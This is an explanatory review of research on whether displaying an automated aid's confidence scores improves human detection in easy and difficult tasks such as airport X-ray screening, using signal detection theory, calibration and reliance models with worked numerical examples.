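# Showing users an AI system's confidence: effects on detection in easy and difficult tasks

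## What the user is shown and how detection is measured

In many jobs, people look at an image and decide whether something is in it, such as a knife in a suitcase, a tumour in a scan or a vehicle under camouflage. An automated aid advises the person making that decision. Some aids only mark a suspicious spot, while others also display a level of confidence, often as a percentage. Researchers have tested since the 1980s whether displaying confidence improves detection.

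An airport security officer screening baggage has little time for each X-ray image, the items in each bag overlap, and nearly all the bags are harmless. *Toward Automatic Threat Recognition for Airport X-ray Baggage Screening* (Liang, Sigman and colleagues, 2019) presents a prototype, built with funding from the US Transportation Security Administration, that runs each scan through a neural network and draws a box around any detection that scores above a threshold. The display could also show the system's confidence, such as "82%" next to a red box around a dark shape beside a laptop in a crowded bag. The questions are whether the number helps the screener more than the box alone, and whether that depends on how hard the image is.

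The research is commonly read as showing that a confidence display helps when the person is uncertain and hurts when the task is easy. The experiments behind that reading showed people different kinds of information and scored them in different ways, and these differences matter when interpreting the results.

### Cues, overall reliability and confidence scores

The red box is a cue, a mark that points to a possible target. It looks the same whether a detection barely clears the threshold or clears it easily. A statement of overall reliability, such as "this system is right 90% of the time", describes the aid's record over many cases, so it is the same for every bag. A confidence score varies from bag to bag, and the 82% is the aid's stated probability that its judgement on this bag is right. If the aid judges a bag clear and shows 82%, the stated chance of a target is 18%, but a hurried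 reader could easily take it to be 82%.

A system's overall reliability is a poor substitute for a score on the single case. Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2022), in *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty*, tested 100 professional screeners in a simulated task, most of them with an explosives detector that highlights areas of the image. The detector gave an alarm on 75% of the images with a bomb and on 9% of those without one, and 4.2% of the images had a bomb, so it was right 90% of the time. In 10,000 such images there would be 420 bombs, of which the detector would catch 315, and about 862 false alarms. Only about 27% of its alarms would therefore be right, while nearly 99% of the images without an alarm would have no bomb. A screener who took "90% reliable" to be the chance that an alarm is right would overestimate that chance by a factor of three. The share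 of alarms that are right also depends on how common bombs are. If half of the images had a bomb, 89% of the same detector's alarms would be right.

In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) had 30 instructor pilots each fly 28 simulated approaches with an aid for detecting and handling ice on the aircraft. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half saw a continually updated confidence reading. The second group had significantly fewer icing-related stalls and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. The type of information shown therefore mattered, though a reading that changes during a flight differs from a number that appears once beside a box.

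Evidence about one kind of display does not establish the effects of the others. A cue can direct the user's eyes, which a statement about reliability cannot do, and a score can rank two bags that the system has marked with a box. Maltz and Shinar's 2003 experiments concerned cues, and the combat identification work of Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) mainly concerned overall reliability, so neither is by itself a test of case-by-case scores.

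Real displays may combine these elements, and the elements may interact. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) suggests that once users have seen a fairly high stated accuracy, the confidence score acts as a tiebreaker in whether they follow the aid. Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, showed 18 students at a simulated subway checkpoint a red rectangle, a stated reliability of 70%, 80% or 90% and, in one condition, a graded message such as "Danger" or "Warning". The stated reliability was also the true reliability, so the design cannot separate the effect of having a better aid from the effect of knowing that it is better. Users may also trust some parts of a display more than others. A person could well think that a detector is usually right but that its percentages are worthless. *Understanding the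 Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) uses separate questions for trust in an AI system's predictions, in its confidence scores and in its overall capability.

### Signal detection theory

A screener answers yes or no to whether a bag contains a target. If it does, yes is a hit and no is a miss. If it doesn't, yes is a false alarm and no is a correct rejection. NYU's *Signal Detection Theory* uses the example of a radiologist looking for a tumour, who faces the same four possibilities. The hit rate is the share of bags with a target that get a yes, and the false-alarm rate is the share of bags without a target that get a yes.

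Neither the hit rate nor the false-alarm rate measures skill on its own. A screener who stops every bag has a perfect hit rate but also stops every harmless bag. Signal detection theory therefore separates the ability to distinguish between targets and non-targets from the willingness to say yes. It assumes that each image gives the observer some amount of evidence, in this case how gun-like the contents look. Bags with guns look more gun-like on average, but the evidence varies from bag to bag, and the bell curves for bags with and without guns overlap. The observer sets a cut-off, called the response criterion, and says yes to any image above it. Raising the cut-off reduces both false alarms and hits. Both rates can improve at once only if the curves overlap less.

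Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the peaks of the two curves in standard deviations:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A d′ of 0 means that the observer cannot tell the two sorts of bag apart. The criterion has its own measure:

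c = −0.5 × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Negative values of c mean a readiness to say yes, positive values a reluctance, and 0 no leaning either way.

*Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives the example of an observer with a hit rate of 0.9332 and a false-alarm rate of 0.3085. The z values are 1.5 and −0.5, so d′ is 1.5 − (−0.5) = 2 and c is −0.5 × (1.5 − 0.5) = −0.5. Suppose these are our screener's rates after her employer installs a new display, and that her hit rate was previously 0.6915 and her false-alarm rate 0.0668. Her earlier z values were then 0.5 and −1.5, so d′ was also 2, but c was +0.5. The table shows the results before and after the change for 1,000 bags, 100 of which contain a target, alongside those for a display that does improve sensitivity.

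| | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct rejections | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No display | 69 | 31 | 60 | 840 | 2 | +0.5 |
| Display that only moves the criterion | 93 | 7 | 278 | 622 | 2 | −0.5 |
| Display that improves sensitivity | 93 | 7 | 60 | 840 | 3 | 0 |

The display that only moves the criterion finds 24 more targets, but it also stops 218 more bags that contain none. The screener could have got the same result without it by being more suspicious. This may be worthwhile at an airport, where missing a bomb is far worse than searching a bag unnecessarily, but the screener is no better at telling which bags contain targets. The percentage of correct answers is also an unreliable measure of detection, because it depends on how common targets are. It falls here from 91% to 72%, but would have stayed at 81% if half of the bags had contained targets.

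Shifts in the criterion can still improve detection. *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) describes the usual model of how people use an aid that gives only yes-or-no judgements. In this model, the person becomes more willing to say yes after an alarm and less willing when there is none. A competent aid is more likely to sound an alarm for a bag with a target than for one without, so these case-by-case shifts raise the combined d′ of person and aid, even though the person is no better at seeing targets. A display that made the person more willing to say yes by the same amount on every bag could not raise d′.

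The model also specifies how far she should shift her criterion. If both kinds of error are equally bad, and she and the aid judge independently, she should say yes whenever what she sees is more than (1 − p)/p times as likely to come from a bag with a target as from a bag without one, where p is the probability of a target given the aid's output. If an alarm comes with a trustworthy 82%, the threshold is about 0.22, so she should stop the bag even if what she sees is four times as likely to come from a bag without a target. At 55% the threshold is 0.82, and she should rely mostly on what she sees. If the alarm comes without a percentage, she has to guess p from experience. In the experiments that Bartlett and McCarley cite, people moved their criterion in the right direction after an alarm or a silence, but not far enough.

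Very easy images make d′ awkward to use. A perfect hit rate has an infinite z value, and a common repair, described by Stanislaw and Todorov, replaces a rate of 1 with (n − 0.5)/n, where n is the number of target images. A flawless screener then gets a z of 1.64 if the experiment had 10 targets and 2.58 if it had 100. The length of the test alone therefore changes d′ by nearly one unit. Also, when people already score close to perfect, no display can improve their scores much.

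The measure also assumes that the two curves are normal and equally wide. Researchers cannot test this assumption with yes-or-no answers, but they can if observers rate how sure they are. Each step of the rating scale then acts as a separate criterion, and plotting the resulting hit rates against the false-alarm rates gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under this curve runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect discrimination.

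### Calibration

The advice to stop the bag at 82% depended on that number being trustworthy. Calibration is how closely an aid's stated confidence matches how often it is right at that confidence. If an aid is well calibrated, about 82% of the judgements it makes with 82% confidence are right. The two invented aids below gave the same scores on 300 bags.

| Stated confidence | Judgements | Right: aid A | Right: aid B |
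|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 100 | 65 | 80 |
| 80% | 100 | 80 | 80 |
| 95% | 100 | 95 | 80 |
| All | 300 | 240 | 240 |

Both aids are 80% reliable overall. Aid A is perfectly calibrated. Aid B's low scores are too low and its high scores are too high, so a user who followed it when it showed 95 and doubted it when it showed 65 would be reacting to differences in score that don't reflect its accuracy.

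An aid that printed 80% on every bag and was right on 80% of them would be perfectly calibrated, but its scores would add nothing to a statement of its overall reliability. The scores therefore also have to be higher when the aid is right than when it is wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) calls this property metacognitive sensitivity and models it separately from the aid's accuracy. In some cases in the model, people do better with a less accurate AI system than with a more accurate one because the less accurate system's confidence better separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Such cases also occurred in an experiment with perceptual judgements.

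Words show a system's calibration less clearly than percentages do. Based on the message frequencies Zhou planned for the experiment, "Danger" would be right 69% of the time when it came from the 70%-reliable system and 89% of the time when it came from the 90%-reliable one. "Warning", which also counted as advice that a target was present, would be right less than half the time from either system.

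An aid can also be well calibrated over all cases but poorly calibrated on some types of case. For example, when an aid shows 82% confidence, it might be right 82% of the time overall, but 95% of the time on tidy bags and only 60% on crammed ones. The 82% shown to a screener checking a crammed bag would then be much too high.

Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, use "calibration" in a second sense, to mean the match between a person's trust and what the automation can do. Users can trust an aid far too much even when its scores are accurate, so the two kinds of calibration need separate tests.

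### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Lee and See distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour. A pilot may trust an autopilot but not rely on it because there is no time to switch it on. Reliance is how much a person's decisions follow the aid. Over-reliance is following it more than its accuracy warrants, and under-reliance is following it less than its accuracy warrants. In older papers, these are often called misuse and disuse.

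Studies measure reliance on advice in different ways. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses a stricter test, in which people answer, see the advice, then answer again, and over-reliance means abandoning a correct answer for wrong advice. Someone who would have missed a knife anyway and accepts a wrong "clear" has over-relied under the first definition but not the second. The stricter test cannot detect reliance when the first answer and the advice agree. A simpler measure, the switch fraction, is how often people change their answer to match the aid's. As *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out, such measures describe how much people rely on an aid, but not whether they should have.

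Counting every acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance also has a hindsight problem. A person with no evidence of her own does best to follow an aid that is right 90% of the time, even though she will then accept wrong advice one time in ten. The pattern of her responses over many cases shows whether she follows the aid too much.

Both faults can occur in the same people. Huegli and colleagues found that when electronic devices stayed inside bags, screeners ignored many of the detector's alarms and missed many bombs. Screeners also missed most of the bombs the detector failed to flag, which the researchers attribute to over-reliance. That explanation is less certain for devices inside bags, because the unaided group screened only devices placed separately in trays. It is therefore unknown how many of the bombs inside bags screeners would have found without the detector.

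People should make better decisions if they rely on an AI system in the right cases, but this needs its own evidence. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020) therefore states two hypotheses: that people trust an AI system more on cases where its confidence score is higher, and that showing the score makes the final decisions more accurate.

### Difficulty and the feeling of uncertainty

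Difficulty here mainly means that people do poorly on a case without the aid. Huegli and colleagues varied difficulty by showing the same kinds of bomb, built into the same kinds of device, either alone in a tray or inside a packed bag. A case that is hard for people may still be easy for the aid. A scanner that measures at two X-ray energies can distinguish materials, so a detector that uses this information may find a bomb that clutter hides from the eye. Aids also perform worse on some kinds of object than on others. The best model that Liang and colleagues tested reached an average precision (a combined measure of finding threats and avoiding false boxes, with 1 as perfect) of 0.985 on containers of liquid but only 0.818 on sharp objects.

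To measure how confidence scores affect detection, an experiment has to vary them separately from how hard the images are to search. In Zhou's experiment, the images with less confident messages were also harder to search. If people do worse on those images, the cause could be either the message or the image.

People's own uncertainty follows task difficulty reasonably well on average. Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020) tested 122 airport screeners and found that their confidence was high where their unaided performance was high. The link is weaker in individual cases. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) reports a correlation of 0.48 between people's confidence ratings and their accuracy at each rating, where 1 would be a perfect match. Confidence can also change without a change in performance. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted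 Decision-Making* (2026), participants' confidence rose over the stages of the task, but adding an explanation to the AI system's answer did not improve their accuracy.

The common reading of the research therefore mixes feeling with performance, because "when the person is uncertain" refers to how someone feels and "when the task is easy" refers to how well people do. The two can differ, as when a screener is quite sure that a bag is clear but has overlooked a knife lying edge-on to the beam. The bag is hard even though it feels easy to her, and a reliable confidence score of 82% shown beside the knife would help her more than it would on most bags, provided that she gives it any weight.

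## How much an aid can add on easy and difficult cases

Someone who used an aid perfectly would gain less from it as the task became easier, but would never do worse with it than without it. Real users can do worse, and some simple ways of using an aid improve performance on difficult images but reduce it on easy ones. Signal detection theory predicts both results.

Suppose that half of the bags contain a target, that missing a target is as bad as stopping a harmless bag, and that neither the screener nor the aid leans towards yes or no. Accuracy then depends only on d′, and the proportion of bags an observer judges correctly is Φ(d′/2). Φ is the inverse of z, so it converts a position on the normal curve into a proportion. The aid has a d′ of 2 on every bag, so it is right 84.1% of the time. Working alone, the screener has a d′ of 1 on crammed bags and is right on 69.1% of them. On tidy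 bags, her d′ is 3 and she is right on 93.3%.

### The optimal rule

The best way for a screener to combine the aid's report with what she sees is to multiply the odds. If the odds of a target are 3 to 1 given the aid's report, and what she sees is 4 times as likely when the bag contains a target as when it doesn't, the combined odds are 12 to 1. This assumes that she and the aid make errors independently. When a bag contains a gun, the aid must be no more likely to miss it if she misses it than if she finds it.

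Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, which makes it possible to work out the team's d′. For an observer with a given d′, the logarithm of this likelihood ratio follows a bell curve for each kind of bag. The two curves have means d′² apart and a standard deviation of d′. Adding the aid's logarithm to the screener's puts the means d′person² + d′aid² apart, and the new standard deviation is the square root of that sum. Dividing the distance by the standard deviation gives

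d′team = √(d′person² + d′aid²)

On crammed bags the team's d′ is √(1 + 4) = 2.24, so it judges 86.8% of them correctly. On tidy bags its d′ is √(9 + 4) = 3.61, and it judges 96.4% correctly. The same aid therefore adds 17.7 percentage points to the screener's accuracy on crammed bags and 3.1 on tidy ones.

Some of this difference arises because she can gain at most 6.7 points on tidy bags. But the gain is also smaller in d′, which has no such ceiling. It is 1.24 on crammed bags and 0.61 on tidy ones. The gain in d′ equals d′aid² / (d′team + d′person), and the denominator grows as the person improves.

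The formula also shows why perfect use of the aid never harms detection, since the square root of the sum cannot be smaller than either d′ alone. More simply, the screener can always ignore the aid or always copy it, so her best strategy is at least as good as either. Both arguments leave out the time and attention needed to consider the advice.

The shrinking gain depends on the aid being equally good on easy and difficult bags. If the aid's d′ always matched the screener's, it would add 6.9 points when both had a d′ of 1, 8.0 points at 2 and 5.0 points at 3, so the gain would grow and then shrink as the task got easier. Errors that screeners and aids share would reduce the gain at every level of difficulty.

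### Rules that can do harm

Under the much cruder coin-flip rule, the screener keeps her answer when the aid agrees and picks one of the two answers at random when it doesn't. She then gets 76.6% of crammed bags right, which is better than she does alone, but only 88.7% of tidy bags, compared with the 93.3% she would get without the aid.

Under probability matching, the screener sides with the aid in a disagreement as often as the aid is right in general, here 84.1% of the time. People do something similar in many guessing tasks. *Posterior Probability Matching and Human Perceptual Decision Making* calls this strategy surprising, because someone who thinks an answer has a 70% chance of being right chooses it only 70% of the time, and so sometimes picks the answer they think is less likely. Probability matching gives 81.8% accuracy on crammed bags and 85.6% on tidy ones. It is more accurate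 than the coin flip where the aid is better than the screener, but it lowers her accuracy even more than the coin flip does where she is better than the aid.

Both rules have the same weakness. If a user settles a fixed share q of disagreements in the aid's favour, whatever she sees in the image, the team's accuracy is

q × the aid's accuracy + (1 − q) × the person's accuracy

The user's accuracy with the aid is an average of her own accuracy and the aid's, so it can never exceed the better of the two. The aid helps her where it is more accurate than she is and harms her where it is less accurate. Her results would therefore match the common reading of the research, with a benefit on difficult images and a loss on easy ones, even if the aid displayed no confidence.

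Considering an aid's advice can also make a user less accurate. In *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?*, Lehner, Mullin and Cohen (2013) imagine an aid that is right 70% of the time and a user who is right 60% of the time on her own. When she rejects the aid's advice, she has less time left to solve the problem and is right only 40% of the time. If she accepts half of the advice at random, together they are right 55% of the time, less than either alone. If she accepts 70% of the good advice and 30% of the bad, the figure rises to 66%, still below the 70% she would get by accepting everything. She has to be better at telling good advice from bad for the two together to outperform both the aid and the user alone. For example, with an aid that is right only 55% of the time, accepting 90% of its good advice and 10% of its bad advice gives 68%. Lehner and colleagues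 suggest that an aid could flag cases where its advice is doubtful, for instance because much of the data is missing. A confidence score for each case could serve the same purpose.

A user who does weigh the strength of the evidence can still go wrong by giving both sources equal weight. The team's d′ is then (d′person + d′aid)/√2, or 2.12 on crammed bags and 3.54 on tidy ones, both close to the optimum. But the team does worse than its stronger member alone when the weaker member's d′ is less than about 41% of the stronger one's. Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2012) describe this pattern in *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition*, where pairs of people looked for a patch of slightly higher contrast. Pairs with similar sensitivity did better than their better member, while very unequal pairs did not. The suggested explanation is that people express a single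 level of confidence, so a partner cannot separate how strong the evidence looked from how reliable the speaker is. A calibrated percentage from an aid avoids this problem because it already accounts for the aid's reliability.

### The contingent-criterion rule

The optimal formula assumes that the aid reports how strong its evidence is. For aids that give only a yes or a no, the usual model is Robinson and Sorkin's contingent-criterion model of 1985, in which the user shifts her criterion after each report. Its threshold, β, is (1 − p)/p, where p is again the probability of a target given the aid's report. In the example, β is 0.19 after an alarm and 5.3 after a silence. The user should therefore overrule an alarm only if what she sees is more than 5.3 times as likely with a harmless bag as with one that contains a target.

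These values are the same for crammed and tidy bags, but they require very different shifts in the criterion. *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, a supplement to *Leaving money on the table* (2025), gives the conversion c = ln β / d′. On crammed bags the criterion should move by 1.67 standard deviations in either direction, and on tidy bags by only 0.56. The supplement then mixes the two criteria to find the team's hit rate:

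hit rate = HRaid × Φ(d′/2 − c₊) + (1 − HRaid) × Φ(d′/2 − c₋)

HRaid is the aid's hit rate, d′ is the person's sensitivity, and c₊ and c₋ are her criteria when the aid raises an alarm and when it doesn't. The formula for the team's false-alarm rate replaces HRaid with the aid's false-alarm rate and d′/2 with −d′/2. On crammed bags, the team's hit rate is 0.841 × 0.985 + 0.159 × 0.121 = 0.848. Because neither the aid nor the person is biased towards yes or no, the team also gets 84.8% of all crammed bags right. On tidy bags, it gets 95.6% right.

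On crammed bags, the aid lifts the screener from 69.1% to 84.8%, but the aid alone would have reached 84.1%. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, calculated the best possible results for many such pairs of person and aid. The team improves most on its better member when the two have similar abilities. A person with a d′ of 1 can reach at most about 2.06 with an aid whose d′ is 2, about 1.3 with an aid whose d′ is 1, and about 1.08 with an aid whose d′ is 0.5.

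Meyer and Kuchar also calculated what happens when users shift their criterion too little or too much. If the shift is too small, performance falls towards what the person would achieve alone, and if it is too large, performance falls towards what the aid would achieve alone. Relying too little on a weak aid therefore does almost no harm, whereas relying on it too much can make the person perform worse than they would without it. With a strong aid, relying too little is the more harmful mistake. A screener who always relies on the aid to the same degree could easily make both mistakes on the same day, by following it too little on crammed bags and too much on tidy ones.

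### What a confidence score adds

After a plain alarm, the screener has to use the same β of 0.19 each time, while a calibrated score lets her adjust β to the case. The table gives the right β for three scores and the share of the aid's false alarms that a perfect user would overrule at each score.

| Aid's stated probability of a target | β | False alarms overruled on crammed bags | False alarms overruled on tidy bags |
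|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.82 | 62% | 92% |
| 75% | 0.33 | 27% | 87% |
| 95% | 0.05 | under 1% | 70% |

If an aid reports a 95% chance that a bag contains a target, the odds are 19 to 1 in favour of a target. If what the screener sees is 50 times as likely to come from a harmless bag as from one containing a target, the combined odds are about 2.6 to 1 against a target, so she should trust her own strong evidence over the alarm. If it is only twice as likely, the combined odds are still 9.5 to 1 in favour of a target, and she should accept the alarm despite her slight doubt.

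The scores affect her decisions much more on crammed bags than on tidy ones. A typical harmless crammed bag gives her evidence of only 1.6 to 1 against a target, which almost any score can outweigh. For a tidy bag, the typical evidence is 90 to 1, enough to outweigh even a 95% alarm. She doesn't need to classify the bag as easy or difficult, because the strength of her evidence already reflects its difficulty.

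The next table shows the percentage of correct answers under each rule, with the same aid and a wider range of skill. The last two columns assume perfect use.

| Person's d′ | Person alone | Coin flip | Probability matching | Yes-or-no aid | Aid with scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0 | 67.1 | 78.7 | 84.1 | 84.1 |
| 1 | 69.1 | 76.6 | 81.8 | 84.8 | 86.8 |
| 2 | 84.1 | 84.1 | 84.1 | 90.3 | 92.1 |
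| 3 | 93.3 | 88.7 | 85.6 | 95.6 | 96.4 |
| 4 | 97.7 | 90.9 | 86.3 | 98.4 | 98.7 |

The aid helps most when the user can detect nothing on her own, but its confidence scores then add nothing, because she should follow the aid even when it reports only 55% confidence. The scores add 2.0 points at a d′ of 1, 1.8 points at 2 and only 0.3 points at 4. They are most useful to someone who can see enough to catch some of the aid's errors but still needs its help. The aid as a whole therefore becomes more useful as the task gets harder, but the scores do so only up to a point.

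Percentage points may also understate the value of confidence scores on easy images. At a d′ of 3, the scores cut errors from 4.4% to 3.6%, a reduction of nearly a fifth, which matters if each error is a missed bomb. At a d′ of 1, the reduction is about an eighth.

### What people did with a 93%-reliable aid

Bartlett and McCarley compared people's performance with these rules in three experiments with a total of 113 participants. Participants judged whether an image of blue and orange dots was mostly blue or mostly orange. Each dot had a 52% chance of taking the dominant colour, so the images were hard to classify. After practising, participants judged 100 images alone and 100 with an aid, and learned after every image whether they had been right. The aid had a d′ of 3 and was right 93% of the time, and the instructions included the 93% figure.

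In the first experiment, participants saw the aid's judgement before the image, along with a rating of how strong that judgement was, such as "Orange 2.14". In the second, the aid gave only the colour. The third experiment brought back the ratings and added a score, with five points gained for each right answer and five lost for each wrong one.

The aid raised d′ in all three experiments, by 0.48 in the first, 0.55 in the second and 0.58 in the third. Based on the average hit and false-alarm rates, accuracy rose from about 84% to about 90%. A participant who always copied the aid would have been right 93% of the time.

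The next table shows each rule's predicted aided d′, calculated from participants' unaided d′, minus their observed aided d′. A positive number means that participants did worse than the rule predicted.

| Rule | Experiment 1 (ratings) | Experiment 2 (colour only) | Experiment 3 (ratings and points) | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal weighting | 1.06 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Equal weighting | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
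| Optimal contingent criterion | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| No only if both say no | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| More sensitive party decides | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Probability matching | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Coin flip | −0.23 | −0.28 | −0.31 | −0.27 |

People's performance fell between that of probability matching and the coin flip, the two least efficient rules. Performance would have been better if the person or the aid, whichever was more sensitive, had made every decision.

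Participants did not appear to be matching probabilities, because that rule predicts much larger shifts towards the aid's answer than they made. Their criterion c averaged −0.54 when the aid reported orange (the target) and +0.60 when it reported blue. The ideal values were −1.19 and +1.19, so they shifted about half as far as they should have. A contingent-criterion model with shifts of this size fitted the data about as well as a model in which each person sides with the aid in a fixed share of disagreements. Bartlett and McCarley prefer the contingent-criterion model, because the other fitted only if those shares were spread almost evenly from 0 to 100% across participants. The models differ on easy images, where someone who shifts her criterion too little will still overrule the aid when she sees the answer clearly, but someone who defers at a fixed rate will give up some clear judgements.

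The ratings brought no visible benefit. Bartlett and McCarley suggest that participants ignored them to save effort. The form of the rating may also have contributed. Given how the aid worked, a rating of 2.14 meant odds of about 600 to 1 that its answer was right, whereas 0.20 meant less than 2 to 1. Participants learned only that a higher rating meant the answer was more likely to be right, and they saw no stated probability like the 82% beside the red box. However, the title of a later study by Bartlett and McCarley, *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence in an Aided Signal Detection Task*, suggests that wording or layout was not the main problem.

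The comparison between the first two experiments is also less decisive than it looks. The 95% interval for the difference between them includes an advantage of up to 0.27 in d′ from the ratings, which is close to the gain of about 0.31 that perfect use of the ratings would have given over perfect use of the colour alone. There is much stronger evidence that people fell far short of the performance that even a yes-or-no aid allowed.

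All the images in these experiments were about equally difficult, and the aid was more sensitive than the average participant, so even a poor rule for using it was likely to help. The experiments could not show whether using the aid in the same way would hurt people on images they judge better than it does.

### Later tests

Researchers have since found that people also use aids inefficiently in more realistic tasks. *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* replicated the result with a security task. *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (2024) found that aided performance again came closest to the least efficient models when people judged whether two faces belonged to the same person. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* reports that people matched faces more accurately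 with an algorithm's help, but on average less accurately than the algorithm alone. Those who trusted the algorithm improved more but also seemed more likely to accept its mistakes.

People can appear to use a poor aid efficiently without being skilled at using aids. Bartlett's doctoral thesis, *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* (2018), compared aids that were right 60%, 85% and 96% of the time. Sensitivity was higher with the two better aids, but people came closer to the best result possible with their aid as its reliability fell. The ideal response to a nearly useless aid is to ignore it, so people who habitually rely too little on aids happen to respond correctly.

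Two studies varied difficulty directly while testing the models. In *Identifying inefficient strategies in automation-aided signal detection*, Tikhomirov, Bartlett and colleagues (2023) had participants use numerical readings to tell signals from noise. The signal and noise readings overlapped more for one group than for the other, which made that group's task harder. The best-fitting model was a mixture in which people sometimes shift their criterion and sometimes defer to the aid. If that is right, people sometimes disregard their own evidence, which would cause harm on easy cases.

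The larger test, *Leaving money on the table*, assigned 127 people to different levels of task difficulty and aid reliability. Aided performance was below the optimum in all conditions, and the gap was largest when the task was most difficult and when the aid was most reliable. People did not increase their reliance enough when the task was harder or the aid was more reliable. An aid can therefore add the most on difficult tasks, but people also leave more of the possible gain unused on those tasks.

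Results on the size of the benefit are less consistent. In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, people classified shapes with aids of high or low reliability. Aids made processing more efficient on difficult tasks when each person used one type of aid at a time, but the advantage was less apparent when the types were mixed at random. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* compared people of different skill instead of images of different difficulty. An aid improved detection among novices, whose d′ averaged 1.32, but not among certified screeners, who averaged 2.31. The theory predicts this pattern, but the difference in benefit between the two groups just missed significance (p = 0.06). The certified screeners did no worse with the aid, so the study shows no sign of the loss that a coin flip could cause.

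Meyer and Kuchar's review of earlier experiments is better evidence that an aid can do harm. People gave too little weight to good aids. They also kept responding to aids with little or no validity, and so did worse than they would have alone. That shows harm from a bad aid, which is not quite the same as harm from a good aid on an easy image.

All of these models assume that the aid changes only how the person decides, not what she sees. But Meyer and Kuchar mention an experiment by Papastavrou and Lehto whose data suggested that people's sensitivity may differ depending on whether an alert is present, perhaps because they look more carefully after one. A mark on the image could affect sensitivity more, since it also shows the person where to look.

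## How cues change search for easy and difficult targets

A box showing where to look can save a screener a lot of searching when a target is hard to find, but it can also draw her eyes away from a knife the aid has missed.

### Maltz and Shinar's study

The claim that aids do harm on easy tasks comes partly from Maltz and Shinar's *New Alternative Methods of Analyzing Human Behavior in Cued Target Acquisition* (2003). Observers searched for targets using an imperfect cueing system, and Maltz and Shinar varied the complexity of the task and the reliability of the cues. They also introduced one measure of how an observer's search unfolded over time and another of how much the observer relied on the cue.

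Cueing generally improved performance in complex tasks and reduced it in easy ones. Observers' reliance on the cue correlated with task difficulty and with how reliable they thought the cue was. Maltz and Shinar concluded that designers should add a cue only when the task is hard enough to justify the intrusion.

Maltz and Shinar probably showed no confidence scores with their cues. Their abstract mentions the reliability of the cueing system but no confidence score for individual cues. Wickens and Colcombe's *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* cites their study several times on how people respond to an aid's misses and false alarms, but cites other experiments when discussing alerts that show how confident the system is.

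The abstract gives the direction of the effects but not their size, the number of observers or the kind of images. It also doesn't specify whether people became less accurate on easy tasks or only slower, or, most importantly, whether this happened with good cues or only with poor ones. Wickens and Colcombe cite the study, together with a later one, as evidence that people may keep relying on an aid that is right less than about 75% of the time, even when they would do better to ignore it. If cues like that caused the loss on easy tasks, the result shows the harm of a bad aid, as Meyer and Kuchar's review does, and provides little evidence about good aids on easy images.

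The correlation suggests that observers relied on the cue less when the task was easy. If so, copying the aid's mistakes should have done the least damage there. Either observers still copied the aid more than they should have, or the cue interfered with their search even when they didn't follow it.

### How much searching a cue saves

Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Fast, Accurate, But Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, use a standard model of search in which a person inspects one object after another until she finds the target. On average she finds it halfway through, so

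search time = a + nT/2

Here n is the number of other objects, T is the time she takes to inspect and reject one of them, and a is the time for everything else, mainly confirming the target and responding. With a perfect cue she inspects only one object, so the search takes a + T. In an earlier experiment from the same laboratory, people looked for objects placed around a room, and a cue that was always right cut the average search from 10 seconds to 5. Warden and colleagues used these results to estimate a at 4.6 seconds and T at 0.29 seconds.

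With those values and 40 other objects, a search takes 10.4 seconds unaided and 4.9 seconds with a perfect cue, a saving of 5.5 seconds. With four other objects, the cue saves only 0.3 seconds. Warden (2024) notes in *Enhancing Visual Search Performance* that some targets stand out so clearly that the number of other objects makes no difference. A cue does not shorten the search for these targets.

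An imperfect cue also costs time. Suppose the user always checks the marked object first and, if it isn't the target, searches the rest as usual. She spends T on the cue every time and avoids the search only when the cue is right, so if r is the share of cues that are right, she saves roughly

r × nT/2 − T

This is positive only if r is greater than 2/n. Among 40 objects, a cue saves her time if it is right more than 5% of the time, but among four it has to be right more than half the time. A cue that is right 83% of the time saves 4.5 seconds among 40 objects and 0.2 seconds among four. She also needs time to notice the cue and work out what it refers to. In the earlier experiment, a small map of the room saved about a second less than an arrow pointing at the object. An extra second would still leave a saving of about 3.5 seconds among 40 objects, but it would turn the saving among four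 into a loss.

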